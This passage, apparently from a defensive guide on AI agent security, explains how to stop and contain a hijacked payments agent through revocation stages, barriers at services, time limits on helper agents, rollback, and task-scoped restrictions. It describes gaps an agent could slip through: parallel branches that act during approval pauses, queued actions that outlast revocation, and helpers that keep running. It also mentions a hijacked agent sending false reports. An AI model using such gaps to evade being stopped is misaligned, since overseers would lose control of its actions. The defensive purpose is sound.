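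Even a seemingly clear sign of an attack can be wrong. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested a system that planted a false credential and revoked the access of any agent that used it. Three attacking agents lost access within a minute of receiving the credential, while other agents kept theirs. But in another run, a legitimate agent lost its access because it used the planted credential even though it already had the correct key.

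Approval can also fail if the agent's own software provides the pause. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six common agent frameworks. In every one that could pause for approval before an action, the pause held one branch of the work while a parallel branch could still act. Payments might prepare a second transfer while it waits for Mendes to approve the first. The enforcement point should therefore hold the transfers itself.

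### Revoking access in the middle of a task

Suppose the company revokes the Payments agent's credentials after 17 of 40 transfers. The 18th transfer may already have reached the bank, even though Payments has not marked the invoice as paid. If another copy of the agent takes over immediately, it could pay that invoice again. Separate software should compare the unfinished work with the bank's list of transfers before releasing the invoice and any money Payments had reserved.

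The revocation also has to reach every enforcement point. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sending software has queued the notice |
| C2 | A receiver has acknowledged it |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and saved it |
| C4 | Every enforcement point applies it |
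| C5 | No revoked action takes effect during a set period |

They count a revocation as complete only when C0, C4 and C5 all hold. For Payments, a pass could mean that every enforcement point confirms the change and the bank's list shows no new transfer from that copy in the next ten minutes.

In their main experiment, two receivers were each responsible for passing revocations to four enforcement points. The researchers let one receiver acknowledge and save the notice but blocked it from passing the notice on. In each of 30 rounds, 112 of the 225 calls that should have failed still took effect. The design fixed this share in advance, because the four cut-off enforcement points handled those 112 calls, so the result does not estimate how often revocation fails in practice. It does show that a receiver can acknowledge a revocation that is never enforced. In a smaller test with a live agent,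 145 actions took effect after a partly delivered revocation, and none did after a fully enforced one.

An enforcement point that has lost its connection cannot receive a revocation. Short-lived credentials limit how long it can keep accepting the revoked authority.

Stopping an agent's process and revoking its token may not stop actions it has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that has already placed a message in a queue and reserved something with an outside service. The controller receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the task's token and detects that the process has exited, but another program can still read the message and complete the action. Payments could leave a scheduled transfer behind in the same way.

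Zhu and Wang add a barrier at the service that carries out the action. The transfer service would refuse anything that depends on the revoked authority, whoever delivers it. In a small set of tests, late actions went through when they used cancellation alone and failed when they combined revocation with the barrier. They also distinguish proof that work has ended, proof that it continues, and having no proof either way. A timeout is not proof of either, so the company should not treat it as a successful stop.

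### Helpers that keep running

If Payments has started a helper to look up bank codes, the helper might keep running after Payments stops. Reid and colleagues recommend that stopping an agent also stop every agent below it. As a backup, each helper should have a time limit, and the platform should cap the number of helpers and the resources they use.

Stopping everything below Payments goes too far if a helper also works for Matching. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking only the link between two agents, so that a helper stays active as long as it has another valid source of authority. If the company withdraws authority from Payments and Matching at the same time, the helper must stop. Software that checks each withdrawal separately could wrongly keep it running, because the other source would look valid each time.

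The surviving helper also has to drop the work it was doing for Payments. Zhu and Wang allow it to continue a piece of that work only after a fresh check shows that the other authority covers exactly that work. Without that check, the helper could finish a transfer for Payments while presenting Matching's permission to read purchase orders.

### What the stopped agent has already passed on

Revocation does not undo what Payments has already done. The company should start from the earliest suspicious action, which may have happened weeks before the alarm, and use the trace identifiers and record versions to find everything that depends on it.

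The search may turn up transfers, payment statuses, notes and replies that Intake based on those notes. The company can ask the bank to recall a transfer and can check each payment status against the bank's list. It should keep the notes as evidence but block other agents from reading them until somebody has checked them. If an email has already reached a supplier, the company can only send a correction.

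Reid and colleagues say reviewers need the authority to roll back staged actions, which an agent has prepared but which have not yet taken effect. If the transfer service held each transfer for an hour before sending it to the bank, the company could cancel the most recent ones without asking for the money back.

### Whether suspicion should spread

The agents that dealt with Payments are worth checking, because Intake may have passed along the email that hijacked Payments, and Orchestrator may have acted on Payments' false reports. But every agent in the invoice system works with Orchestrator, so automatically spreading the risk score from agent to agent could shut down all of the company's payments.

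A false alarm about one agent could restrict several if agents pass on their scores. Suppose each agent adds half of its score to the score of every agent it works with, and the limit is 3. If Payments scores 8, it adds 4 to Orchestrator's score and puts Orchestrator over the limit. If Orchestrator then sends half of that back, Payments rises to 10 without any new evidence.

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose spreading restrictions only along the affected task. A task can be in normal, restricted or "jail" mode, and jail mode allows only a small set of low-risk actions. An agent's current permissions are those that pass three conditions:

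```
Permitted now = delegated to the agent
                ∩ allowed in the task's current mode
                ∩ allowed by policy, given the state of the agents involved
```

If the company discovers that Intake was hijacked while it recorded invoice 8860, Payments might still read that invoice but not pay it, and could continue with unrelated invoices. A problem in Payments would also make the software recheck Orchestrator's earlier work on the same invoice, without treating Orchestrator itself as hijacked. If the software cannot get current information about an agent that matters to the decision, it refuses the request.

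Khan and Syed present worked examples but no measurements, and they assume that other software detects the problem correctly. Their approach seems better than spreading a score because it follows which tasks actually depend on each other. But like the parent links in an audit trail, it can miss false bank details that Intake saved in an earlier task. And if an attacker has altered the Payments agent's saved memory, every task that used that memory is suspect.

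When Payments' score crosses its limit, a reviewer should read the related entries from Orchestrator, Intake and Matching before the company restricts any of them. The company should then restrict the tasks that depended on the suspicious work, and restrict another agent as a whole only if there is evidence against that agent.
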